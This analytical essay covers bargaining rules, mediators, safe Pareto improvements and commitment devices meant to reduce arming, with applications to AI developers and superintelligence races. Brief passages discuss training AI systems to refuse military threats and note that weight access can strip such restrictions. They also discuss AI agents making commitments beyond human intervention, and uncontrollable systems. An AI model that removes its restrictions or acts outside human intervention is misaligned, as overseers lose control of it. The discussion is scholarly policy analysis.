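An armed party offered 50 each cannot tell whether its opponent is armed, but under the mediator's plan there is a 58 per cent chance that it is. Fighting would bring the armed party 40 against an armed opponent and 64 against an unarmed one, an average of 50, so it has no reason to refuse. An unarmed party therefore sometimes gets 50 from an armed opponent, when in direct talks it would have had to admit its weakness and accept 36.

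The mediator's plan makes unarmed parties better off and gives armed ones only what they could expect from fighting, whereas direct talks have nearly the opposite effect.

| | Chance that a party arms | Chance of war | Joint payoff after arming costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 50% | 25% | 86.0 |
| Direct talks, as in the example | 56% | 28% | 84.4 |
| Confidential mediator | 44% | 17% | 88.7 |

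The mediator tries only to prevent war in the present dispute, after both sides have decided whether to arm. But Meirowitz and colleagues prove that a mediator with the same powers who also aimed to discourage arming could do no better. To deter an unarmed party from pretending to be armed, the mediator keeps the reward for appearing strong as low as possible, which also minimises the reward for becoming strong.

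The plan works only if the mediator can abandon the talks. If it always found a settlement for two parties that said they were armed, unarmed parties would claim to be armed too. The result still holds if there is a small chance that the mediator is unwilling to leave, or that the parties resume talks without it. The result also depends on arms being hidden, and Meirowitz and colleagues leave open how inspections or espionage would change it.

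#### The mediator in the laboratory

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested a plan of this kind on 144 people. Pairs bargained over 100 units. If they failed to agree, the total shrank to 70. A strong player facing a weak one then took all 70, and players of equal strength got 35 each. In one version, players talked directly. In another, they reported their strength to a computer that carried out the best plan, which the experimenters had displayed on a screen.

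The computer made weak players more honest. When each player had an even chance of being strong, 57 per cent of weak players admitted their weakness to the computer, compared with 31 per cent who did so to their opponent. But pairs reached peace 55 per cent of the time with the computer and 57 per cent without it. In theory, pairs using the computer could have reached peace 87 per cent of the time.

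When weak players claimed to be strong, the computer abandoned the talks more often. Strong players who had reported honestly also rejected more than a third of the equal splits they were offered. They had some reason to, because a strong player is barely willing to accept an equal split under the plan even when every report is honest. If some of the players who claim to be strong are really weak, fighting becomes the better choice for strong players.

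Casella and colleagues conclude from their results that some caution is needed in using such mediators to limit arming. Their experiment did not test arming, because it assigned strength at random. But in theory the mediator reduces arming partly because armed parties accept equal splits, and many players in the experiment did not accept them.

### Making war less destructive

Outsiders can make war less harmful without joining the talks, for example by promising humanitarian aid or help with rebuilding. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, a 2019 follow-up by Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, models a government facing a challenger, such as a rebel group, that can secretly arm. The government makes one offer, which the challenger accepts or answers with war. An unarmed challenger will accept a low offer, but an armed one will accept only a high offer.

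Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100, and one of them, the challenger, can arm at a cost of 8. If the challenger is unarmed, a war leaves 80, of which it can expect 10 per cent. If it is armed, a war leaves 60, of which it can expect 40 per cent. With these values, the challenger arms 29 per cent of the time and the chance of war is 14 per cent. If aid reduces the losses from either kind of war by 10, the challenger arms 39 per cent of the time and the chance of war rises to 16 per cent.

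The parties' combined payoff is 92 with or without the aid. More frequent wars and extra spending on arms use up everything the aid saves. The challenger gains 4 and the government loses 4, because the government has to offer more to satisfy an armed challenger.

In this model, help that raises an armed challenger's chance of winning, but not an unarmed one's, encourages arming. It also makes war rarer, because the government makes the high offer more often. A designer therefore could not conclude from fewer wars that the parties had less reason to arm.

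The evidence from real wars is disputed. Meirowitz and colleagues describe political scientist Alan Kuperman's argument that the expectation of Western intervention did much to escalate tensions in the former Yugoslavia. Rupen Cetinyan replied that expected intervention should mainly change the terms of a settlement, not the chance of war. Nobody can run a controlled experiment with real wars to test this.

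*The Costs of Conflict*, by Smith, Houser and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment that gives more direct evidence on arming. Pairs of subjects competed over a prize of 100 in each of several rounds. In the first round, each bought up to five units of arms at 10 apiece, saw what the other had bought, and chose peace or conflict. If both chose peace, they divided the prize in proportion to their arms, but had to pay for those arms again in every round. After a conflict, the winner took what was left of the prize for all the rounds, and neither had to pay for arms again.

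| What a conflict destroyed | Average arms bought | How often subjects chose conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units, however many arms they had | 3.85 | 72% |
| 10 units for each unit of arms | 3.03 | 37.5% |

If each subject had three units of arms, a conflict would destroy 10 under the first arrangement and 60 under the second. Subjects armed more and fought more when conflict was milder, as the moral-hazard argument predicts. The difference in arming was smaller than the theoretical prediction of five units each under the first arrangement and two under the second. The comparison also does not isolate the response to milder conflict, because under the second arrangement each extra unit of arms reduced the prize its buyer might win.

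### Simulated conflict still rewards weapons

A simulated conflict has to reward weapons about as much as a real one would, or the better-armed party would be worse off agreeing to it. In the lottery for territory that DiGiovanni and colleagues describe, a weapon improves a party's odds by the same amount as it would in the war. If A alone had armed in the running example and the simulation ignored its arms, a breakdown would leave both parties with 20. A could get 30 from a real fight, so it would refuse the simulation.

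Whether simulation makes arming more attractive depends on whether arms make a clash more likely. In the running example, suppose talks are equally likely to fail whatever the parties have built. Simulation raises A's payoff after a breakdown by 10 if B is armed and doesn't change it if B is unarmed, whether or not A is armed. Simulation therefore doesn't affect A's reason to arm.

In the model of hidden arms, however, only armed parties end up fighting, so the danger of war discourages arming. Suppose the parties without a mediator still demand 64 if armed and 36 if unarmed, but two armed parties now hold a lottery for the undamaged prize instead of going to war. Each expects 50 from the lottery, compared with 40 from war. Arming then gains a party 14 whether or not its opponent is armed, and costs only 9, so both parties always arm. Wars no longer occur, but the parties together spend 18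 on arms, and their joint payoff falls from 86 to 82.

This loss is consistent with the definition of an SPI, because the lottery makes both parties better off for any given choice of arms and demands. The loss comes from a choice they made earlier because they expected the lottery.

### Two conditions on demands

The same problem arises with the demands that parties bring to an SPI. The procedure may leave a party's demand of 60 per cent unchanged, but that party might have demanded only 50 per cent if it had expected a real conflict. DiGiovanni argues that counterparts who foresee this will join only if joining does not encourage higher demands, and suggests two ways to make that condition precise.

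Participation independence requires a party to demand what it would have demanded if its counterpart had not joined the SPI, so the counterpart cannot worsen its own bargaining position by joining. Foreknowledge independence requires a party to demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would not join.

A party can meet the first condition but not the second. In DiGiovanni's example, the party demands 60 per cent whether or not the counterpart joins, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known the counterpart would stay out.

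The choice between demanding 50 and 70 shows how this can happen. Suppose the counterpart is equally likely to ask for 30 or 50, and the party must commit to its demand before it learns whether the counterpart will accept the safer procedure. The party does better by demanding 70 if it thinks the chance that the counterpart will accept the procedure is above 4/7. Its demand is the same whether or not the counterpart joins, so it meets participation independence. But if the counterpart stays out, the party is committed to 70, even though it would have demanded 50 had it known that a clash would mean war.

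It could try to correct this by demanding 70 from counterparts that join and 50 from those that do not, but that would violate participation independence and give counterparts a reason to stay out. To meet both conditions, it has to demand 50 from everyone.

Participation independence is easy to satisfy when parties choose their programs independently, because neither party can choose its program in response to the other's, and a renegotiation program makes the same demand as the strategy it replaces. This helps explain why each party prefers renegotiation in the model by DiGiovanni and colleagues.

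The argument for foreknowledge independence is less settled. Its clearest advantage is protecting a party that adopts an SPI and then meets counterparts that refuse to use one. The party demands no more than it would have without the SPI, so adopting the SPI does not cause more conflict with those counterparts.

This condition may also affect when a party should adopt a surrogate goal. An AI system that adopts the goal before setting its demands has a reason to avoid provoking threats against that goal, because it already cares about it. If it sets its demands first, it knows that later threats will target something it does not yet care about. Oesterheld has raised a related concern that someone who plans to give an AI system a surrogate goal in 20 years might make riskier decisions in the meantime, including about how to train it.

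DiGiovanni treats both definitions as provisional. The 2026 agenda leaves open whether foreknowledge independence is necessary, when the difference between the two conditions would matter in practice, and what AI developers would have to do to meet each one. One practical question is which bargaining decisions developers should leave to a later system that already has a surrogate goal.

Neither condition, as DiGiovanni defines it, applies directly to arms. In the lottery example, armed and unarmed parties make the same demands as before, but more of them are armed. A designer could add a similar condition requiring each party to build only the arms it would have built if it expected a real conflict. Other parties would find this hard to check, since much of the building happens in secret and years before the talks. Even if everyone complied, the SPI would only keep arming at its old level.

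### Which designs reduce the reward

| Design | Reward for arming in a settlement | Damage if talks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | Removes it, if the parties keep to the earlier date | Unchanged |
| Equal sacrifice and similar division rules | Reduce it in some disputes, but not when the parties can freely share money | Unchanged |
| ROSE value | Removes it for harm a party can do whatever the other does, and limits it for conditional threats | Unchanged |
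| Confidential mediator | Reduces it in theory | Less frequent war in theory, but not in the laboratory |
| Surrogate goals and simulated conflict | Leave it in place, and may increase arming | Reduce it |

A designer who wants both effects can combine an SPI with one of the designs that reduce the reward for arming. For example, the parties could divide the gains using a frozen baseline and, if talks fail, simulate the conflict. In the running example, arming would then bring no gain whether the talks succeeded or failed.

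The combination is weaker when arms are cheaper. If they cost 6, a freeze deters arming only while the chance of failed talks is below 60 per cent. Simulation does not change that threshold, but it means the parties lose less by holding out, so they may reject settlements more often. If that raises the chance of failure from 50 to 65 per cent, arming becomes profitable again despite the freeze.

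## Obtaining the stronger party's agreement

A frozen baseline or a division rule that is less sensitive to threats discourages arming only if the parties use it, and a party that has already become strong may do better by refusing. To be accepted, a settlement must meet the participation condition, which requires that each party get at least its actual no-deal payoff, whatever baseline the division rule uses.

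Suppose the agreement is still worth 100 and both parties had no-deal payoffs of 20 on the baseline date. Since then, A's payoff has grown to 60 and B's has fallen to 10. The frozen baseline would give each party 50, but A would refuse because it can get 60 without B. B would refuse anything below 10, so any division both accept gives A between 60 and 90. If the designer insists on 50 each, there is no agreement, and the parties together get 30 less than they would with one.

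### A frozen division that bends

The designer could abandon the frozen baseline and split the surplus over the current no-deal payoffs, which would give A 75 and B 25. Alternatively, the designer could keep the frozen division and adjust it only enough to meet the participation condition, which would give A 60 and B 40. Under this second rule, if one party's no-deal payoff is higher than its frozen share, that party gets its no-deal payoff and the other gets the rest. Otherwise, each party gets its frozen share.

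| What A does | Added to A's share by split-the-surplus | Added to A's share by the bending rule |
|---|---|---|
| Raises its own no-deal payoff from 20 to 50 | 15 | 0 |
| Raises it further, from 50 to 60 | 5 | 10 |
| Cuts B's no-deal payoff from 20 to 10 | 5 | 0 |
| All of these | 25 | 10 |

Arming to raise a no-deal payoff from 20 to 60 is therefore profitable under the bending rule only if it costs less than 10. Under the split-the-surplus rule, the limit is 20, or 25 if the same spending also cuts B's no-deal payoff to 10. In the running example, neither party's no-deal payoff ever exceeds 30, so the division would not bend and arming would earn nothing.

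Under the bending rule, however, each unit A adds to its no-deal payoff beyond 50 earns it a full unit instead of half. Suppose A is already at 60 and could reach 70 by spending 7. It would gain 5 under the split-the-surplus rule and 10 under the bending rule, so the spending would be worthwhile only under the bending rule. The bending rule is better at discouraging parties from becoming strong than at restraining one that is already strong.

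Harming B can also benefit A. If A seizes what B loses, A's no-deal payoff rises, and A gains from any part of the rise above 50. If B is the stronger party, with a no-deal payoff of 60, A can recover 10 by cutting that payoff to 50.

Under a similar rule, which economists call "deal-me-out", the parties split the whole sum equally unless one of them would do better by leaving. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, explain why self-interested bargainers might settle this way. A party that could get 30 elsewhere can't credibly threaten to walk away from an equal share of 50, so the 30 should not affect the deal. Their experiment supported this prediction. Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, tested several rules on agreements that nobody could enforce. The best fit was a version of deal-me-out in which the temptation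 to break an agreement affected whether people would accept an equal split but not how they calculated it.

A gains nothing from an agreement that gives it exactly 60. If it believes it could get 63 alone, it will refuse. Even if it agrees that it could get only 60 alone, it loses nothing by holding out for more, while B stands to lose 30. The designer could add a margin of 5, so that A gets 65 and has something to lose. However, the reward for building up from 20 to 60 would then be 15 instead of 10.

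### Unequal strength in the laboratory

*Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015; final version 2017) reports an experiment on what stronger and weaker players will accept. Pairs of subjects bargained over a prize of 549 points. If they failed to agree, each bought units of effort, and a player's chance of winning the prize equalled their share of the total effort. A unit cost the two players 4 and 5 points in the nearly balanced version, and 2 and 7 points in the unequal version.

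The computer proposed a division to some pairs, and both players had to accept it to avoid a fight. The proposal split the surplus over what each player could expect from fighting. Other pairs made simultaneous demands and fought if the demands added up to more than the prize.

| How the pairs bargained | Conflict when strength was nearly balanced | Conflict when strength was unequal |
|---|---|---|
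| Accepting or rejecting a proposal | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| Making their own demands | 26.9% | 53.2% |

An outside proposal was therefore most useful when one player was much stronger, but the players had to be limited to accepting or rejecting it. When the experimenters only suggested the same division and let unequal players make their own demands, 51.2 per cent of pairs still fought.

The experimenters also gave unequal players the proposal designed for nearly balanced ones, which offered the stronger player 305 points. In theory, that player could expect about 332 from fighting, so the offer violated the participation condition. Stronger players rejected it 45.4 per cent of the time.

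Meeting the condition did not guarantee acceptance, though. In the nearly balanced version, the stronger player could expect only about 169 points from a fight, yet stronger players rejected an equal split 35.1 per cent of the time. In the unequal version, the proposal that followed strength offered weaker players 122 points, far more than the 27 they could expect from fighting, yet they rejected it 32.9 per cent of the time. Herbst and colleagues suggest that people care about how their payoff compares with the other player's. A designer who concentrates on satisfying the stronger party may therefore lose the weaker party's agreement.

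When unequal players agreed on their own demands, the result was close to the bending rule. The stronger player received an average of 312 points, slightly less than the 319 from fighting. The weaker player received 178, compared with about 3 from fighting, so the gain from peace went to the weaker side. But these players agreed less than half the time, and nobody tested whether they would have accepted such a division as a fixed proposal. The experimenters also assigned strength at random in each round, and players who had paid to become strong might have insisted on more.

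### Why a party that grows stronger may break its promise

A's acceptance now is not enough if A expects to be stronger later. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes this as a commitment problem. Two states may both prefer some peaceful agreement to war, but nobody can make the rising state keep to it once its power has grown, so the other state may attack while it still has the advantage.

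Suppose A and B divide 100 every year for ten years. B is stronger this year, but from next year A could get 60 a year without a deal, and B only 10. If B attacks now, it will get 500 over the ten years, A will get 200, and the fighting will destroy the other 300. Both would do better if they agreed that B would take everything this year and they would split the 100 equally each year after that, which would give B 550 and A 450. But from the second year, A would be getting 50 when it could get 60 without a deal, so B can see that A would break the agreement.

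| How the parties divide each year's 100 from the second year | B's yearly share | B's total, if it also gets all of the first year's 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A takes as much as B will tolerate | 10 | 190 |
| Split-the-surplus rule | 25 | 325 |
| Bending rule | 40 | 460 |
| Equal split, if something could bind A | 50 | 550 |

B attacks unless it expects at least 500 from peace, so only the equal split would prevent war. If an attack would bring B only 400, the bending rule would also prevent war, but the split-the-surplus rule would not. The bending rule leaves the weaker party the most that the stronger one can promise without being bound, and so the least reason to attack early.

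Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Ignoring the lower value people put on later payoffs, B prefers to fight now when

increase in what A can secure by force > total to be divided − what A and B can each secure by force now

In the example, what A can secure rises by 340, from 200 to 540. This is more than the 300 that peace would save, so bargaining fails. In Powell's simplest model of war between patient states, if fighting destroys a fifth of what they are disputing, the declining state attacks when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If power shifts more slowly, the states can keep adjusting their agreement without fighting.

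Fearon argues that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if the rising state is not planning an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to press too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had good reason to press harder, and Austria would have had to give way. Fearon thinks this prospect made Germany more willing to risk war, though it probably did not cause the war by itself.

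The rising state may be able to avoid an attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, an article on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, describes Debs and Monteiro's finding that a state will not begin a military build-up if its rivals can fully observe it and attack before it is finished. On their account, preventive war requires some uncertainty about what the other side is building. Calculating the parties' shares from a frozen baseline does not require inspections, but the parties may still need them to feel safe enough to wait.

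The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a state that is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what the United States could do if other governments feared that its AI would let it threaten their survival. They doubt that AI will necessarily give any state such dominance, since the state would also have to protect itself from retaliation. But a rival that expected such dominance could attack even if it was wrong.

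### Adopting the rule before anyone knows who will be stronger

Parties can agree on a rule most easily when neither knows whom it will favour. Suppose one party will have a no-deal payoff of 60 and the other 10, and each is equally likely to be the stronger. Each then expects 50 on average under both the split-the-surplus rule and the bending rule. If the bending rule saves them from spending on arms, both should prefer it.

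The parties can agree to the bending rule without thinking their chances are exactly equal. If A's chance of becoming the stronger party is p, its expected share is 25 + 50p under the split-the-surplus rule and 40 + 20p under the bending rule. If the split-the-surplus rule would also lead each party to waste 6 on arms, A does better under the bending rule as long as p is below 70 per cent. The more arming the bending rule prevents, the more confident a party can be of its future strength and still agree to it.

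This approach suits AI developers that expect the lead to change hands, but it is less promising for a state that expects to remain ahead. Patell and Guest think there is some chance that the United States will acquire powerful AI well before other countries, partly because a small lead could grow as AI systems help build better ones. The more likely this seems, the less the United States would gain from a rule that protects whoever falls behind.

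Early adoption also does not solve the commitment problem. The parties may have been sincere when they signed, but the stronger one will later compare the agreement with what it can get at that point. A rule adopted early is most likely to last if its terms can bend whenever the stronger party would otherwise get less than its no-deal payoff.

### Side payments and linked issues

B could keep the frozen division and pay A 10 to accept it. If the parties are dividing money, this has the same result as the bending rule, since A ends with 60 and B with 40. Compensation is more useful when B can offer something that A values more than B does. If B grants A fishing rights worth 10 to A but only 4 to B, A still gets 60, but B keeps 46.

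Herbst and colleagues cite experiments by Kimbrough and Sheremeta in which one player could offer the other a side payment before a possible conflict. Players used these payments to avoid conflict, and larger payments made it less likely.

The main weakness is that the payment rewards A for the strength that made the payment necessary. A party that expects others to buy its consent has a reason to become harder to satisfy. The designer can limit this by fixing the payment in advance, but the amount may then be too small if A grows stronger than expected. A may also take a single payment and later demand more. Yearly instalments give A a reason to keep cooperating, but B must continue to prefer paying to fighting.

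States that lag in AI could offer the leader access to markets, minerals or electricity if it accepts limits. A fixed sum might not keep the leader in the agreement for long because, as Patell and Guest point out, amounts that seem very large today could seem trivial after AI has produced massive economic growth. A share of some future income would keep its value better. The leader could also share medical advances or other benefits, which would give its rivals more to lose from attacking it without requiring it to give up its lead.

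### Lowering the payoff from refusing

Other parties can also make refusal less attractive. Suppose several states promise to stop trading with A if it rejects the frozen division, which would reduce A's no-deal payoff from 60 to 45. A would then accept 50, so the division would not have to change.

This method relies on threats, which the settlement was supposed to make unprofitable. Under the bending rule, the power to cut A's no-deal payoff from 60 to 50 is worth 10 to B, so B has a reason to build that power if it costs less than 10. The coalition could limit the problem by agreeing in advance to sanction only a party that refuses the agreed division, and just enough to make refusal unprofitable. Someone would still have to decide whether A had refused and how much harm was enough.

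The threat must also be believable. If A refuses anyway, the coalition's members lose trade with A by carrying out the threat, so each would rather let the others do it. A strong party can also make separate offers to the members with the most to lose.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence. Both countries would be the first members of its governing council, because no agreement on AI could work without them. The proposal meets the participation condition partly by giving the strongest states control over the agreement. The coalition could put pressure on a company or a smaller state, but it would have much less power over the United States or China. If either left, the other members might have little to threaten it with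 except very damaging measures.

A leader may also overestimate its payoff from refusing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing to build superintelligence could start a war, produce a system nobody can control, or disrupt a state's own political system. If A's 60 came with a one-in-four chance of losing everything, its expected payoff would be 45, and it would do better to accept 50. Nobody would need to threaten A, but A would have to believe that the risk was that high and that an agreement would remove it.

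The paper describes this situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state would cooperate if it were sure the other would too. One state could promise to cooperate if the other does. But the paper expresses doubt that any realistic commitment could change what states prefer when they believe their survival is at stake. A conditional promise can therefore reassure a state that already wants to cooperate, but it won't restrain one that believes it can win the race safely.

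### Outside enforcement

If an outside enforcer can hold the stronger party to a settlement, that party has to consent only once. Courts play this role for companies that sign a contract. A government could go further and require AI developers to join a settlement as a condition of operating in its territory, so that the strongest company could not simply refuse. The government would have to be stronger than the companies and not depend on the leading one for its own security. States have no comparable authority above them.

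The penalty needed to enforce an agreement also depends on how it divides the gains. Tatur, who studies which bargaining norms are easiest to sustain, gives an example in which two people make a product together. The finished product is worth 100, but either person can steal it before it is finished and sell it for 60. To prevent theft, the penalty must be at least 60 minus the smaller of the two shares. An equal split needs a penalty of 10, while a division of 60 and 40 needs 20.

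Now suppose theft is easier for one person because the other would have to spend 5 to steal. The division that needs the smallest penalty to enforce now gives 52.5 to the first person and 47.5 to the second, with a penalty of 7.5. Their potential gains from stealing differ by 5, and the division shifts by half of that. The split-the-surplus rule responds to differences in no-deal payoffs in the same way. A society that always chose the norm needing the smallest penalty would therefore still reward people for becoming better at taking things.

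An equal split takes more enforcement as the difference between what the two parties could gain by stealing grows. If A could gain 80 by stealing and B could gain 40, the division that needs the smallest penalty would be 70 for A and 30 for B, with a penalty of 10. An equal split would need a penalty of 30. The designer has to decide whether an equal split would prevent enough arming to justify the extra enforcement.

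The division that is easiest to sustain also depends on who is easier to catch. In another version, anyone who tries to take more than the norm allows may be detected, and the risk rises with the amount. Detection ends the cooperation and leaves that person with nothing. If A is half as likely as B to be caught for the same attempt, and both care only about the average amount of money they get, the easiest division to sustain gives A two-thirds. A state that could hide data centres better than its rival would have a similar advantage. Tatur does not ask whether or when people will adopt the norm that is easiest to sustain, so these results describe how hard a norm is to sustain once it exists.

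#### Assets in escrow

If no one can enforce the agreement, the stronger party could hand over a valuable deposit in advance, which it would lose by breaking the agreement. In the ten-year example, A gains 10 a year for nine years by abandoning the equal split, so a deposit worth more than 90 would make it keep its promise. B would then get 550 from peace and have no reason to attack.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it used AI to threaten another state's survival. This would give other states better evidence of peaceful intentions than spending the same money at the outset. A government that planned to dominate its rivals would also pay to appear peaceful, since it would have even more to gain from avoiding an early attack. A government that makes a deposit loses the money only if it breaks its promise. But the deposit must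 be worth more than the gains from domination, which could be enormous, and whoever holds it must be able to keep it from a state that has become far more powerful.

### Commitments that bind successors

The people who make an agreement may not be the ones who have to keep it. Powell mentions that one Congress cannot bind the next. Patell and Guest describe a related difficulty, the type-shift problem, in which a government's aims may change because new people take office or because the same people become more ambitious once they have overwhelming power. Other states may therefore distrust a promise even if they believe the leaders who make it.

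Public promises can help if breaking them would damage a government's reputation. But voters might not punish leaders for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if their country gained. A state that had become dominant might also care less about its reputation abroad. Spreading control over the use of AI among several institutions would make a promise harder to break, though a determined government could eventually change those institutions.

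Patell and Guest also consider binding the AI systems. Developers could train them to refuse any request to help threaten another country's survival. Since AI systems help build their successors, each one would also have to refuse to help build any system that lacks this restriction. If this worked, a later government would inherit systems that it could not use to break the promise.

There are several serious obstacles:

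- Developers do not yet know how to make AI systems refuse such requests reliably, let alone over many generations.
- Someone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply remove many of the restrictions that training adds.
- Other states would have to check the systems they know about and also make sure that there were no secret ones.
- A system that only helped with ordinary science could still produce discoveries with military uses.
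- If people could not change the restriction, they might also be unable to correct a dangerous mistake in the system or remove a harmful principle that someone had built into it.

Controls built into computer chips might make some of these promises easier to check, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a related danger. If a commitment made through an AI agent is credible only when people cannot intervene, parties that want others to believe them have a reason to hand over more control. Several parties might then rush to commit first and make incompatible commitments. If A's system insisted on 75 and B's on 50 whatever happened, they would fail to agree even if both governments later wanted to compromise.

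Patell and Guest conclude that restraint would be very hard to make credible if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. They are more hopeful about realistic conditions, in which rivals are unsure whether such power is possible, whether the United States will get it, and how it would use it. Several imperfect commitments might then be enough to make an early attack look like the worse choice, and they might need to last only until the rivals caught up.

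## Whether the contest moves to the choice of baseline

If the baseline decides the shares, a baseline that gives A 65 is worth as much to A as the weapons that would have given it 65. A party that would spend 10 on arms to gain 15 should be just as willing to spend 10 on historians, lawyers and lobbyists to gain the same amount. On this view, a freeze changes what the parties waste their resources on but not how much they waste. It might even increase the waste, because a weapon affects only the settlements made while it works, but an agreed baseline can affect every settlement for decades.

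Parties can contest a baseline by building up capacity before a baseline date they know is coming, by arguing for a date or principle that suits them, or by manipulating the measurements used to set the baseline. How much the objection matters depends on what these activities cost compared with arming.

### A model of the dispute

Economists call a struggle a contest if each side's chance of winning rises with what it spends relative to the other. In the simplest version, A spends x, B spends y, and

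A's chance of winning = x/(x + y)

Both lose what they spend, whoever wins. Suppose A alone has armed. A wants to use the current no-deal payoffs, which would give it 65 of the 100, and B wants a baseline from before A armed, which would give A 50. The prize, V, is the difference of 15. One more unit of spending raises A's chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so A keeps spending until

V × y/(x + y)² = 1

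B's condition is the same with x and y exchanged, so both parties spend the same amount, V/4, which is 3.75 in this dispute.

| Difference in A's share between the rival baselines | Each party spends | Both spend | Compared with 20 for mutual arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 12.5 less |
| 40 | 10 | 20 | The same |
| 50 | 12.5 | 25 | 5 more |
| 60 | 15 | 30 | 10 more |

The objection is therefore right only when the rival baselines are more than 40 apart. When only A had armed, A received between 40 and 65 under the status quo, conflict, no-harm and equal-division baselines, so a dispute over even the two furthest apart would waste 12.5. But the two states with incompatible records of who controlled a region had baselines 50 apart, so they would waste more on arguing than on arming.

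The break-even point falls when arms are cheaper. If arms cost 3 instead of 10, mutual arming would waste 6, and a dispute over the baseline would cost less than that only if the baselines were less than 12 apart.

The break-even point also depends on how easily spending sways the decision. If we replace x and y in the formula with x^r and y^r, each party spends rV/4. When a careful judge gives little weight to the size of a legal team, r might be 1/2, and the break-even point rises to 80. If r is 2, the parties together spend as much as the prize is worth, and the break-even point falls to 20. A designer can therefore reduce the waste by choosing evidence that money does little to change, such as old tax records, even if other evidence would be slightly more accurate.

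#### Whether the dispute brings back arming

If A can argue for using current payoffs as the baseline, it may arm so that those payoffs favor it. Suppose arms cost 10 and only A has them. A spends 3.75 on the dispute and has an even chance of raising its share from 50 to 65, so it expects 53.75. After subtracting the cost of the arms, it has 43.75, which is less than the 50 it would have had without them.

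| Who arms | Expected payoffs after arms and dispute costs (A / B) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 / 50 |
| A only | 43.75 / 38.75 |
| B only | 38.75 / 43.75 |
| Both | 40 / 40 |

A does better to stay unarmed if B is unarmed, but to arm if B is armed. If A matches B's arms, the two baselines give the same shares, so there is nothing to dispute. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which neither side arms if each is sure the other won't. Each side therefore needs more reassurance about the other if the freeze can be contested.

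#### What the model leaves out

A legal dispute over the baseline does less damage than arming. A breakdown leaves each party with 10 if both have armed, but would still leave each with 20 after a legal dispute. The 20 that the parties spend on arms therefore understates the damage that arming can do.

But an argument about the baseline can end the talks. When neither party is armed, they lose 60 if the talks break down. If the rival baselines are 15 apart and the parties know the dispute might end the talks, the chance of that has to reach about 24 per cent before the dispute is as bad for them as mutual arming followed by a settlement.

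A baseline that governs many settlements is also a larger prize. If the parties will use it ten times, a difference of 15 becomes 150, and they would spend 75 arguing over it. That is less than the 200 they would spend buying new arms before each settlement, but much more than the 20 they would spend on arms that lasted. A designer could make the prize smaller by letting the baseline expire, but each new choice would give the parties another chance to prepare.

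The parties may also differ in how well they argue. If each unit A spends counts for as much as three of B's, A wins three times in four, and each party spends 3V/16. This wastes less than a dispute between equals, but a party that expects such a dispute has a reason to build up archives and legal expertise. Total waste usually rises with the number of parties. When equal parties compete for one prize, two spend half of its value in total and ten spend nine-tenths.

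### Building up before the date

Suppose the parties announce that they will record their no-deal payoffs in a year. If only one party arms before then, it will get 65 in the settlement, so both arm. Each then ends with 40 after paying for its arms, the same as without a freeze.

It could even make matters worse. If the parties will use the record for ten settlements, a party that arms once before the date gains 150 if it is unopposed. Arming would be worthwhile even at a cost of 100, and the party could stop maintaining its weapons afterwards.

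Setting the baseline at a past date prevents parties from arming to improve it. If they can't agree on a past date, averaging over several years helps. Suppose the record covers five years, four of which are already over. Arming in the last year then adds only 3 to a party's share of a single settlement, which is less than the 10 it spends on arming. Arming would still be worthwhile if the party could use the same record in ten settlements.

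Fisheries managers often face this problem. When a government replaces open fishing with individual quotas, it commonly bases each boat's quota on its past catch. Suppose ten boats each catch 100 tonnes, and the government is about to divide a yearly quota of 1,000 tonnes in proportion to this year's catch. A boat that catches 20 extra tonnes will get a quota of about 118 tonnes instead of 100. If a tonne of quota earns a profit of 1 each year for ten years, the extra quota earns 176 in total, so the boat could lose more than 8 on every extra tonne it catches this year and still profit overall. If every boat does the same, their shares do not change, but they take another 200 tonnes from the stock.

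Fishery councils in the United States announce control dates, after which fishing may not count towards a quota. The halibut programme in Alaska gave quotas only to people with landings between 1988 and 1990, and based the amounts on their best five years between 1984 and 1990. The government issued the rule in 1993, and quota fishing began in 1995. Counting landings after 1990 would have rewarded people for fishing only to gain quota.

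It also excluded people who had entered the fishery for ordinary reasons after 1990. Some of them sued, since the law required the government to consider present participation. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1996 but thought the three-year gap pushed the limits of reasonableness. An earlier date gives parties less opportunity to influence the record but excludes more newcomers.

### Disputing what to count

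The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 shows how much can depend on a baseline that sounds like a plain fact. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, proposed that the naval powers stop building capital ships, their largest warships, for ten years and scrap many of those they had. EBSCO's account puts the remaining tonnage at about 500,000 each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan, a ratio that roughly matched existing strength. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes the proposal as an anchor, because the delegates judged every other figure against it.

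But the delegates disagreed about what "existing" meant. American experts counted unfinished ships in proportion to the work done on them. Japanese experts wanted to count only finished ships, which favoured Japan because the Americans had so many under construction. Japanese naval planners demanded at least 70 per cent of American strength, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, and American planners would allow no more than 60. On an American fleet of 500,000 tons, the gap was 50,000 tons, or about one and a half large battleships.

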